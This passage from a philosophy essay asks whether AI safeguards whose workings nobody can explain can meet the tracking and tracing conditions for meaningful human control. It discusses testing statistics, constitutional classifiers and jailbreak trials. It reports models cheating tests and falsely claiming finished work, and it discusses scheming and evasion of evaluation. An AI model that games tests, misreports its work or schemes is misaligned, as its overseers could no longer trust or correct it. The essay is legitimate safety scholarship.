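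The demonstration does not have to show perfection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject a strict reading of the conditionals because it would exclude any system that sometimes gives a wrong answer, including a classifier that is right 98 per cent of the time and almost every other product of machine learning. On their view, a probabilistic system can qualify if it responds to the world well enough, and people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. They would expect a care robot to respond more reliably to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. By the same reasoning, a filter against help with chemical weapons needs a higher threshold than one against bad language.

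Ratti treats control as a matter of degree that increases as the conditions are more fully met. This fits how developers compare two recipes, but to decide whether to release a model, they need a threshold, and neither account specifies one.

Whether a system tracks something can also depend on what its users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent more than is in the tank. It tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't. Likewise, a monitor that regularly misses one kind of deception could be adequate for the team that discovered the weakness but dangerous for a later team that doesn't know about it.

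### The classifier that detected snow

A system can give right answers by tracking the wrong thing. In a well-known example from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a program to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They used only 20 images, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the program answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

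Researchers deliberately made a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies, to see whether people would notice. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were correct, but the program had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten of the students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Then the students saw which parts of each picture had determined the answer. After that, only three still trusted it, and 25 mentioned the background. The sample was small, but more than a third of the students had initially trusted the program despite their training and the two revealing mistakes they had just seen.

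When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the story, the classifier "unfailingly" gets new pictures right. This is not what happened, but it makes their point clearer, because even a perfect record would not have been enough. To track wolves, the program would have to output "wolf" for a wolf but not for a husky, across a great variety of settings, including snow and green vegetation. A program that detects snow does not track wolves, however many pictures of wolves in snow it gets right.

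Such errors also occur unintentionally. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about atheism and those about Christianity. It was right 94.0 per cent of the time on test messages from the same collection, but only 57.3 per cent on websites about the two subjects. The messages contained author names and header information that indicated the right answer. A version trained without many of these clues scored lower on the original test (88.6 per cent) but higher on the websites (69.0 per cent). Anyone who chose between the two by their scores on the original test would have picked the one that tracked the subject less well.

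For the hypothetical company's recipe, the equivalent of snow might be the style of a test question. The model may have learned to admit that it has not checked a calculation when the prompt reads like an exam, but to keep bluffing when an accountant asks midway through a long, messy conversation. The developers cannot rule this out by reading the recipe, because its code does not show which property of a conversation the trained model will respond to.

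### Whose reasons count

The definition requires only that the reasons be human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may be under control even if it does not always follow its operator, as long as it sufficiently follows designers, legislators or other people along the chain. They would expect a self-driving car to obey all traffic rules set by public authorities and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's private interpretation of either. Choosing the relevant reasons is a moral decision, so two people can accept the condition, agree on everything a car does and still disagree about whether it is under control.

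A safeguard against deception has to override some people's wishes. A user may ask the model to invent sales figures for investors, but the investors' reasons for not wanting to be deceived should outweigh the user's, even though they never use the model. The company may also have conflicting wishes, since a model that flatters users may keep them as customers. Developers choose among these wishes and reasons when they decide what a safeguard should respond to.

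Reasons also differ in how closely they relate to an action. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed ordering them on a "proximity scale". Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes one of their examples in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, in which a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. She also intends to go home, get to bed early and do well at her job. The intention to steer right is a proximal reason, which is simple and close to the action. Her broader plans are distal reasons, as are values and social norms.

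A system can follow the first kind and miss the second. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. Whenever the agent declines a meeting, the refusal is reasonable because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most refusals go to students asking for supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. The professor is committed to her students and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but no single refusal reveals it.

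The company's recipe could fail in the same way. Suppose it trains the model to add "I have not checked this" whenever it has the slightest doubt. Each reply is honest, and a developer who reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong. But the developers wanted people to be able to rely on the model, and users who see the warning on every answer will soon stop reading it.

### Reasons that may belong to nobody in particular

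Philosophers use the word "reason" in two senses, and Veluwenkamp argues that writers on meaningful human control have relied on the wrong one. A motivating reason is a state of mind that leads someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet, that belief and desire are her motivating reason. But if it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella.

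Veluwenkamp's argument draws on the theories of responsibility from which the tracking condition comes. Those theories hold that a drug addict with irresistible cravings lacks control over what she does. She has motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her, but she cannot respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping. He concludes that if control over oneself means responding to normative reasons, then control over a machine must mean that the machine responds to them too.

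The distinction between motivating and normative reasons is useful for safeguards because developers can be wrong about their own reasons. They may want a benchmark score to rise because they believe a high score means the model is honest. A recipe that raises the score tracks their motivating reasons. If the model still misleads users outside the benchmark, the recipe fails to track the normative reason, which is that deception harms the people who rely on the answers.

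This reading creates a difficulty, which Veluwenkamp sets out in three premises. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm. The tracking condition is important for this, because the people whose reasons the system follows are supposed to be the ones in control. But the condition cannot help identify who is responsible if all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. Classical utilitarians believe that all reasons are agent-neutral. In their view, if visiting somebody's mother would produce the most happiness, everyone has a reason to visit her. The reasons that a self-driving car follows would then belong no more to its designer than to its operator. Veluwenkamp concludes that the account is incompatible with any moral theory of this kind.

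He sees three options for defenders of the account. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would put them at odds with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons and lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Or they could give up the second premise, so that tracking shows only whether a system responds to the right considerations and the tracing condition alone determines who is responsible. He prefers the last option. It would require little change to the original account, since his evidence for the second premise comes from later papers, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves wrote that their definition of tracking does not specify whose reasons a system must follow.

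Baum and colleagues accept that the reasons are normative and reply that social roles attach them to particular people. The professor has to protect unpublished work because her institution has a confidentiality rule, and make time for certain students because she supervises them. The confidentiality rule may ultimately rest on considerations that apply to everyone, but it governs her agent's behaviour through the positions she holds. Baum and colleagues concede that the account therefore only covers cases where someone holds such a role.

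Developers are such a case. Everyone has some reason to want language models not to deceive people, but those who approve a model for release also have a duty to prevent deception, which a passer-by does not. Even so, this reply probably does not depend on tracking. The model would behave exactly the same if someone else held the post, and we identify whom to ask by the post. This is close to the option Veluwenkamp prefers.

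### An unlawful attack under full control

Meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good, but it is not sufficient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack that gains her a military advantage. The weapon does not respond to many morally important facts, but it responds to the ones she wants it to and carries out her plan. In their view, the attack meets both conditions for meaningful human control, and she is plainly to blame for it.

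This verdict is hard to reconcile with Veluwenkamp's reading. The commander's wish for an advantage is a motivating reason, and no normative reason justified the attack, so on Veluwenkamp's view the weapon did not track the reasons it should have.

The disagreement would matter for a company with bad aims. Suppose its filter removes every true criticism of its products from the model's replies. The filter does exactly what the developers intend and would stop if they changed their minds. If tracking requires good reasons, they lack meaningful control over it, which is an odd result, since the filter follows their intentions. Veluwenkamp could still hold them responsible through the tracing condition, but the 2018 verdict that they control the filter and use it badly is simpler.

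### The condition for a safeguard

None of these writers applies the tracking condition to a safeguard that an AI system designed. Their definitions suggest three conditionals, with H for "this behaviour is harmful" and P for "the safeguard prevents it":

1. H → P. If a behaviour were harmful, the safeguard would prevent it.
2. ¬H → ¬P. If it were harmless, the safeguard would leave it alone.
3. If the developers' reasons changed, they could make the safeguard change with them.

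The first two conditionals correspond to Nozick's pair, with prevention in place of belief. Both are necessary, because a filter could satisfy only the first by blocking everything, or only the second by blocking nothing. In Chen and colleagues' trial on ten failures at once, the highest-scoring version did well on the first conditional but fell short on the second, because it refused too many harmless requests.

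The third is weaker than the others because it uses "could" where they use "would". A training recipe cannot detect when its developers change their minds, or adjust itself to match. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to people and machine together, so the whole system can respond to a new reason if a developer notices it and has some way to make the safeguard reflect it.

### Safeguards with written rules

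Anthropic's constitutional classifiers give developers such a way, even though nobody can follow how their weights work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters that guard a language model, one for what users write and one for what the model replies. The second rates the reply continuously as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

People first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts help with obtaining or purifying controlled chemicals. A language model then writes large numbers of example requests and replies for each category, and a program varies them, for instance by translating or rephrasing them. Anthropic trains the filters, which are also language models, on these examples. AI systems therefore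 produce most of the training data, but people decide which kinds of content the filters should learn to allow or block.

The results bear on all three conditionals. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a first version and offered up to $15,000 for a method that reliably got past it. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This is good evidence for the first conditional, although the attackers extracted some harmful information. The same version did badly on the second conditional because it refused far more requests than later versions did.

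Anthropic then wrote a new constitution aimed at chemical weapons and trained new filters on it. The guarded model refused more than 95 per cent of a set of disguised harmful requests, compared with 14 per cent without the filters, and refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted content essential for keeping refusals in ordinary use low. The new filters illustrate the third conditional, because people changed the rules and obtained a safeguard to match. The results don't isolate the effect of the new rules, because Anthropic had also switched to a different underlying model.

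A written rule states what a filter should do, but the filter may have learned something else. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the constitution makes the *intended* behaviour interpretable. A filter could learn to react to the names of chemicals, much as the wolf classifier reacted to snow, and then block a chemistry teacher while missing a dangerous request in plain words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a later filter of this type, with publicly available weights, whose training data is designed to prevent this. Its constitution lists legitimate contexts such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. The developers use these to build harmless examples that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful requests but differ in intent, just as photographs of huskies in snow share the background of the wolf photographs but show a different animal.

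The recipe in the running example contains no rule that anyone could rewrite. The developers' reasons influenced it only through the benchmarks the agents used to score their attempts. Suppose the developers decide that the model should be free to bluff when a user asks it to play poker. With a constitution, they could add a line about games, have a model write new examples, retrain the filter and check whether it had learned the exception. But they would not know which step of the recipe to change, because they do not know which step makes the model honest.

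The developers could still drop the recipe, or add poker to the benchmarks and set the agents to work again. Judging by the speed of Chen and colleagues' agents, a replacement might take only a few days, and in that sense the third conditional may hold. But the new recipe might share nothing with the old one. The developers could then infer little about it from the evidence they had already gathered, and would have to start testing again.

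## Whether selection and testing can show tracking

The company's developers have almost no evidence about their recipe except test results, so they meet the tracking condition only if tests alone can show how the recipe would behave in situations that have not come up yet.

There is a simple argument that tests can do this:

1. A safeguard tracks harm if its behaviour would vary in the right way when the relevant facts and reasons varied.
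2. Each test creates one such variation and records what the safeguard does.
3. Enough tests of the right kind therefore give good evidence of how the safeguard would behave across the whole range.
4. So developers can show that a safeguard tracks harm without knowing why it works.

This argument fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that an imperfect system can qualify if it responds to the world well enough, though they did not make the argument themselves.

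A high overall success rate does not show tracking. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing is right 99.9 per cent of the time, yet it does not respond to harm at all. The philosopher Max Baker-Hytch classes Nozick's first conditional, sensitivity, as a kind of reliability that concerns only the nearest situations in which the belief is false. Developers therefore have to measure missed harm and needless blocking separately. Pairs of tests that differ only in the relevant fact are especially useful. For example, the model has checked a calculation in one conversation but not in an otherwise identical one. If it reports a check in both, its reports do not track whether it made the check.

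Human reasons come in when people choose the metric, because they have to decide which behaviour counts as a failure and how much each failure matters. The developers in the example might count a false report of a check as deception but let the model compliment a user's mediocre poem. The agents then search for recipes that score well on that metric, and the tests can show only that the model's behaviour follows it. People must judge separately whether the metric follows the developers' reasons, and a higher score on the same metric cannot support that judgment.

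### Computational reliabilism

Scientists already rely on computer simulations of things like climate and epidemics, which have too many steps for a person to check. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) ask what justifies this reliance. If checking every step were necessary, hardly anyone could justifiably believe the results.

Their answer, computational reliabilism, is that a researcher has good grounds to believe a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. They adapt this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too, while a lucky cup from an unreliable machine does not. The drinker can benefit from the machine's reliability without knowing how it works.

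Goldman's original theory does not require the drinker to have any reason to think the machine reliable. Durán and Formanek do require this of scientists, and they name four sources of such reasons:

- verification, which checks that the program correctly implements the intended mathematical model, and validation, which compares its results with the world
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models have in common
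- the record of similar techniques that have succeeded or failed before
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

An unexplained safeguard can draw on only some of these. Held-out tests are a form of validation, and developers can check whether a recipe also works on other models, as Chen and colleagues did. But verification shows only that the code matches its description, since there is no mathematical model of honesty for it to implement. A new kind of recipe has no track record, and experts cannot vouch for assumptions they do not know. Confidence in the safeguard therefore has to come mostly from validation.

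Durán and Formanek also require scientists to show that their checking methods are themselves reliable, but acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends. The company must next justify its deception benchmark. The developers need some reason other than the recipe's good score to think that the benchmark measures deception.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and uses a notorious example to show that accuracy is not enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. They reported about 95 per cent accuracy. To rule out mere memorisation, they retrained the network on the same photographs with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. The network had apparently found a real pattern in the photographs.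 But a person's face is no reason to believe they are a criminal, and the network used no other information. Durán adds that researchers can produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and adjusting a program's settings until it scores well.

Durán therefore wants three kinds of evidence. The first is technical performance, including accuracy. The second is how well a program incorporates relevant concepts and theories, such as what criminologists know about the causes of crime. The third is scrutiny by scientists and the public, who can ask whether the program serves the intended values and goals. Nobody can point to the concept of deception in the company's recipe. If the concept appears anywhere, it is in the benchmark, so outsiders would have to examine the benchmark as closely as Durán wants scientific programs examined.

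The philosopher Alvarado (2024) objects in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that features inside an artefact are indispensable to its reliability. For example, people trust a mercury thermometer at temperatures where they have not tested it partly because they know that mercury expands steadily with heat. Without that knowledge, they would have to test it at each new temperature or risk a wrong reading.

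Reliability also gives people a reason to believe a result, but that may not be enough to justify acting on it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the reasons that reliability provides as defeasible, meaning that further evidence can overturn them. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises work applying computational reliabilism to medicine, which concludes that doctors should not follow even a reliable system's recommendations without further assessment. A company that releases a model acts on its test results on behalf of millions of people, so computational reliabilism supports the argument from testing but is not sufficient to establish it.

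### Ten million uses a day

The third premise of the argument generalises from the tests to the whole range of situations. Developers can use statistics to estimate how well the tests support this generalisation. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 trials, that chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. Developers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

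With ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the tests do not rule out a rate that high. To be equally confident that failures average no more than one a day, the developers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

Even these numbers assume that the trials resemble real use. The trials also have to test the right conditional, which for a filter is that if a request is harmful, the filter catches it. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, 3,000 ordinary requests will contain about three harmful ones, and success on those three is very little evidence of how often the filter misses harm. The developers would have to collect or write 3,000 harmful requests, which may differ from those that real users send.

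Better statistics help with part of this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a way to bound the probability of failures that testers have not yet seen. Developers can check the results as they come in and stop when the bound is low enough, rather than fixing the number of tests in advance. In a simulation designed to be difficult, with failures occurring at a small, fixed rate, the bound held about 96 per cent of the time after 10,000 samples, close to the intended 95 per cent. But the method counts all failures equally, however serious they are.

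Developers can also try to predict failures that they have not observed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query is to elicit an unwanted behaviour, such as giving out dangerous chemical information. The risk from the worst queries rises predictably with the number of queries, so developers can extend the trend from a small test to a large deployment. When the method used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This addresses the problem of scale, but an error of that size could mean 1,000 failures where the method had forecast 100.

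The trend continues only if the rare cases resemble the common ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that a forecast can go wrong when real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lacked. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can succeed. The paper's remedy is fine-tuning, which made a model's worst failures easier to forecast with little or no loss of safety or performance on the main task. A company could similarly have its agents look for recipes whose failures are predictable as well as few, which would give the developers some of what an explanation would have given them.

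A system with a perfect record under one set of conditions can still fail under another. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which went off course and destroyed itself soon after launch. Its guidance software included modules that had worked properly on the older Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and about 37 seconds into the flight its horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number the reused code could store.

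Paul Humphreys uses such cases against reliabilism. He calls them "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and thinks a single one can be enough reason to stop trusting a system, however good its record. Durán replies that the right response depends on the cause. If the error comes from a random fault and does not recur when the program runs again under similar conditions, users may keep trusting it. If the conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of facial recognition cameras, users should suspend their trust until the program can handle the new conditions. If the evidence for the program's reliability was of the wrong kind, they need better evidence.

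These are sensible rules for what to believe after an error. But developers deciding whether to release a safeguard need to know beforehand what will happen, and if the first error could be a catastrophe, a rule for revising their trust afterwards comes too late. Durán does not expect his conditions to cover every case, and he adds that serious errors are a problem for any theory of when to trust algorithms.

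It may be unfair to require reliability on all possible inputs. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that people should not judge an AI system by that standard if it is reliable over a substantial local range. On this view, tests could show the company that there is tracking for, say, office work in English even if the recipe fails on medical questions in Welsh. But the developers have to name the range in advance, and users have to stay within it.

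### The best of 150

The developers picked their recipe from about 150 candidates because of its score, which makes the score misleading in two ways.

One of them is pure chance. Suppose all 150 recipes have a true score of 50, but measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The highest measured score will then be about 63 on average, although the winning recipe is no better than the others. If the recipes' true scores also differ, varying around 50 by about as much as the measurement errors, the winner will have a measured score of about 69 on average and a true score of about 59. It is better than the average recipe, but by less than its measured score suggests.

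A held-out test corrects this if the developers use it once. The recipe was not chosen for its luck on the new test, so its score there will be accurate on average. But if the recipe fails and the developers go down the list until another one passes, the held-out test becomes another round of selection. If a bad recipe has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 bad recipes passes is 64 per cent. Developers therefore need to record how often they have used the test, just as they need to know how many attempts the agents made.

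The other problem is that selection favours recipes that exploit the proxy. A recipe can score well because it makes the model more honest or because it suits a peculiarity of the benchmark, and selecting on scores alone rewards both. Testing on new questions of the same type removes the effect of luck but not of the peculiarity, which is presumably why some of the agents' shortcuts in the study by Wen and colleagues still worked on new data.

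This can get worse as agents search harder. Bowkis and colleagues expect flaws to spread further once agents invent the metrics as well as the methods. A mistake in a metric then affects every study that tries to score better on it. At the hypothetical company, humans still choose the benchmarks, so somebody can at least ask them why they expected a high score to indicate an honest model.

### Behaviour that no test can safely produce

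The argument's second premise assumes that developers can create the relevant situations. For ordinary deception, they often can, because the tests harm nobody and the right answer is clear. If a tester gives a model an impossible programming task, any report of success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite two measurements of this kind from developers' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. The company can test its recipe in much the same way, by comparing the model's claim to have checked a calculation with a log of what it did.

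Scheming is different because developers cannot safely give a model the chance to do serious damage, so they have to judge what proxies imply. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgment about it is systematically flawed.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on recovering from flawed judgment as science often has, because developers who wrongly conclude that a model is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed without good evidence that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. The experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually made them give up the idea, and the mistake did little damage in the meantime.

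Training agents to get better at judging such evidence faces the same obstacle. Developers could train them on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing tests that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the agents will learn to predict the wrong thing. Developers can check directly whether the skill has carried over only if they can already evaluate the harder task, and more tests of the same type would not be enough to solve this problem. Bowkis and colleagues identify two possible solutions, a theory of how trained behaviour generalises or better methods for evaluating the harder task itself.

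### Ten studies with one assumption

Developers usually combine audits, benchmarks and experiments rather than rely on a single test. A dozen favourable results look much more convincing than one, but they add less evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Imagine ten studies of a model. Each has a 0.9 chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 0.3 chance if it is not. All ten turn out to be favourable. If the studies are independent, each makes safety three times as likely relative to danger, so the ratio for all ten is

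0.9¹⁰ / 0.3¹⁰ = 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

Developers who began with even odds would now put the odds that the model is safe at 59,049 to 1.

But suppose all ten studies depend on one assumption, for example that the model cannot tell when it is being tested. There is a 10 per cent chance that the assumption is false, and in that case even an unsafe model has a 0.9 chance of passing each study. The ratio becomes

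0.9¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 10.

The odds that the model is safe fall from 59,049 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The chance that it is unsafe therefore rises from about one in 59,000 to about one in 11, even though every result is the same as before and no study contains a mistake in its calculations.

More studies of this kind would hardly help, because five favourable studies already give odds of 9.6 to 1 and no number of them can take the odds above 10 to 1. Examining the shared assumption would be much more useful. If the developers could reduce the chance that it is false from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the same ten studies would give odds of about 100 to 1. They could also split the ten studies into two groups of five, each relying on a different assumption. If each assumption had an independent 10 per cent chance of being false, the odds would be about 93 to 1.

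The numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows the real ones. Besides the errors shared by copies of one AI model, Bowkis and colleagues mention biases shared by human reviewers and methods shared by research teams. Such links can involve a whole group of papers even if no two of them look connected. They can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it could not becomes unreliable at once. The developers could simplify the calculation by asking an agent to pick the few most important papers, but they would then have to trust its choice.

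In discussing robustness, Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy that show how hard it is to make evidence independent. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into connected regional groups. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional one had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population falling ill. Durán and Formanek take the agreement on timing as good reason to believe the predicted timing. However, the researchers had given both simulations the same starting conditions, so the agreement could not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

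### Trust in the recipe or trust in the process

*Automation collapse*, an online essay, argues that outcome tests are not enough on their own. It distinguishes three ways of using AI to develop safe systems. In the first, humans design the overall method and AI systems fill in the details. In the second, AI systems design the method and humans check only how the resulting models behave. In the third, AI systems still design the method, but humans also check the reasoning behind it.

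The hypothetical company uses the middle option. According to *Automation collapse*, developers can be as confident in this option as in a good version of the others in two ways. They can work out afterwards what the agents did and why the result should be safe, which amounts to checking the reasoning. Or they can have good grounds in advance for trusting the whole process, including the agents, their environment and the tests. In that case, humans have in effect designed a safety method and left the details to AI, so the middle option "collapses" into the first option.

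Limiting the search does not avoid the dilemma. According to the essay, if developers say that 150 attempts are too few for the agents to find a way around the benchmark, they need to understand why that limit is low enough. In a comment on the essay, one reader makes the general point that test results support a claim about a process only together with an argument for why such results bear on the claim.

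This is a serious objection to relying on scores alone, but it leaves room for unexplained safeguards. Grounds for trusting the process have to show that an unsafe recipe would fail the tests, but they don't have to explain the recipe. The company's developers could argue that their tests cover the conversations users actually have, that the agents never saw the tests, that each recipe got one attempt, and that developers can use logs to check whether the model did the checks it reported. Humans can make and assess this argument without knowing why the recipe works. *Automation collapse* does not treat the collapse as bad in itself either. It asks for a safety case, meaning a structured argument that the combination of agents, environment and tests would catch an unsafe result, and for as much scrutiny as a method designed by humans would get.

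According to the essay, developers who have such an argument should also ask whether they need so much automation. A search with fewer options is easier to analyse and secure, and weaker models may be able to carry it out.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check its equations or, if they know no physics, ask who wrote it and how carefully the writer worked. Most real evaluations combine the two, and evidence about the process matters more when the output is harder to judge.

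Carlsmith notes that evidence about the process is often easier to get for human researchers. They usually have good reason to think that their colleagues are honestly trying to do good work, not just to please a reviewer. For AI agents, developers would have to study behaviour on tasks with known answers, or look inside the networks, and then judge whether the same behaviour will continue on tasks whose results are hard to check.

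In the running example, testing the trained model evaluates the recipe as an output, while the number of attempts, the search logs and the agents' record of cheating are evidence about the process that produced it. Two recipes with the same score can therefore deserve different degrees of trust. A recipe that an agent described in advance and that succeeded on its first attempt has better support than one that scored highest out of 150. This evidence doesn't explain either recipe, but it helps developers decide how much to trust the score.

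Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because humans have a good record of evaluating experimental science. He is more worried about research that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy. Searching for a recipe that reduces deception is mostly empirical, but combining the results into an argument for release is at least partly the kind of research he is more worried about.

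### The safeguards for which testing is enough

The simplest way to improve on a single benchmark is to use several held-out tests that differ in method as well as in their questions. A benchmark, an audit of long conversations and a comparison of the model's claims with its logs would probably not all fail for the same reason, and the calculation with two groups of studies shows how much this can add. Variety helps when people can define the failure clearly and recognise it in different settings. It helps less with scheming, because nearly every test for it assumes that the model does not know, or does not care, that it is being tested.

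AI systems can also help with review by reading logs that no person has time for, dividing a difficult question into easier ones, or arguing for opposing answers while a human judges. Carlsmith doubts that such methods are always enough, since a large team of people without training in physics would struggle to assess new work in string theory even if they divided it into small pieces. Bowkis and colleagues add that some smaller questions will still require difficult judgment, and that existing methods do not include a way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

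AI review is most convincing when it searches for failures. If a reviewing model finds a conversation in which the company's model lies about a calculation, a human can read it and confirm the lie without trusting the reviewer. If the reviewer finds nothing, the developers need to know how good it is at finding failures. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help. The share of planted errors the second team finds would give developers a rough idea of how much to trust a review that finds nothing, at least for errors similar to the planted ones.

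Another reply is that the required standard should depend on the stakes. Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and many hold that the harm such an error would do should affect how much evidence people demand. Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that greater risk requires both a higher standard for testing a model against the world and more transparency about the model itself. On her view, developers cannot always make up for a missing explanation with more tests.

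Together, the replies are good enough for safeguards against failures that are frequent, visible and fairly minor. One example is a recipe that makes a model flatter its users less. Testers can stage thousands of conversations, vary whether the user is right, and see what the model does. If the recipe fails one time in a thousand, some users get bad advice, and complaints will soon show whether the tests were misleading. Developers can show tracking for such a safeguard, to a stated standard and over a stated range of uses, without being able to explain it.

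The company's recipe against deception comes close. The developers can test directly whether the model falsely reports having checked a calculation. With varied tests, an honest count of attempts and a safety case for the process, they could therefore reasonably claim that the model tracks the truth about its own checks. They could not extend the claim to deception in general, because tests of calculations show little about whether the model would mislead a user about a medical risk or conceal a mistake in a month-long project.

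Safeguards against deliberate attacks need a different kind of evidence. The bound of 0.1 per cent holds only if failures turn up at random, but an attacker looks for the one phrasing in a million that works and then uses it repeatedly. Trials in which skilled attackers spend hours trying to break a safeguard, such as those of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, are more informative than a random sample of requests. They support a claim about known types of attack, and developers have to test that claim again as attackers learn. When a single success could help someone make a chemical weapon, even a very low failure rate may be too high.

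Testing alone does not establish tracking for safeguards against scheming in highly capable models. Scheming is rare or absent until the stakes are high, developers cannot safely produce it, and many of the studies could fail together. A recipe could pass every test and still fail the tracking condition, because nobody would have shown that it responds to the danger it is meant to prevent. Developers would also need evidence from inside the model or a well-supported theory of how its training generalises, and at least some of them would have to understand that evidence or theory well enough to judge it.

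## The tracing condition

Evidence about a safeguard is useful only if somebody can judge it and feels obliged to act on it. The tracing condition requires such a person. In the formal definition by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, at least one human who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must meet two requirements:

- (a) she understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world
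- (b) she understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward her because of those effects and her role.

The condition extends ownership, the second half of guidance control, from one person's mind to a chain of people and machines. Part (b) requires the person to realise that others might justly blame her. A developer who thinks only that "the company" would be to blame if its model deceived someone does not meet this requirement.

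### Four wordings

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state the tracing condition in several ways, some much easier for a company to meet than others. According to their abstract, it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. This version doesn't require the human to understand anything, so a company could comply by putting an employee's name on every release.

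The formal definition requires a "proper moral understanding", although part (a) is technical. When discussing weapons, the two philosophers ask for a technical and moral understanding, which fits the two parts better. Elsewhere they write that a system is under meaningful human control only if its actions trace back to the "understanding and endorsing" of some person. Endorsing is an extra requirement, because a developer can understand a safeguard and still think it is a bad one.

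Later writers use different versions of the condition. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, uses the thin version, which requires that responsibility be traceable to at least one human. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) requires both moral and technical understanding. It gives the example of a person who supervises an automated vehicle without knowing the traffic rules, and so lacks the understanding she needs. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies the strictest wording to philosophy written with AI, requiring the person who directed the AI to understand the text and endorse it as her own intellectual contribution.

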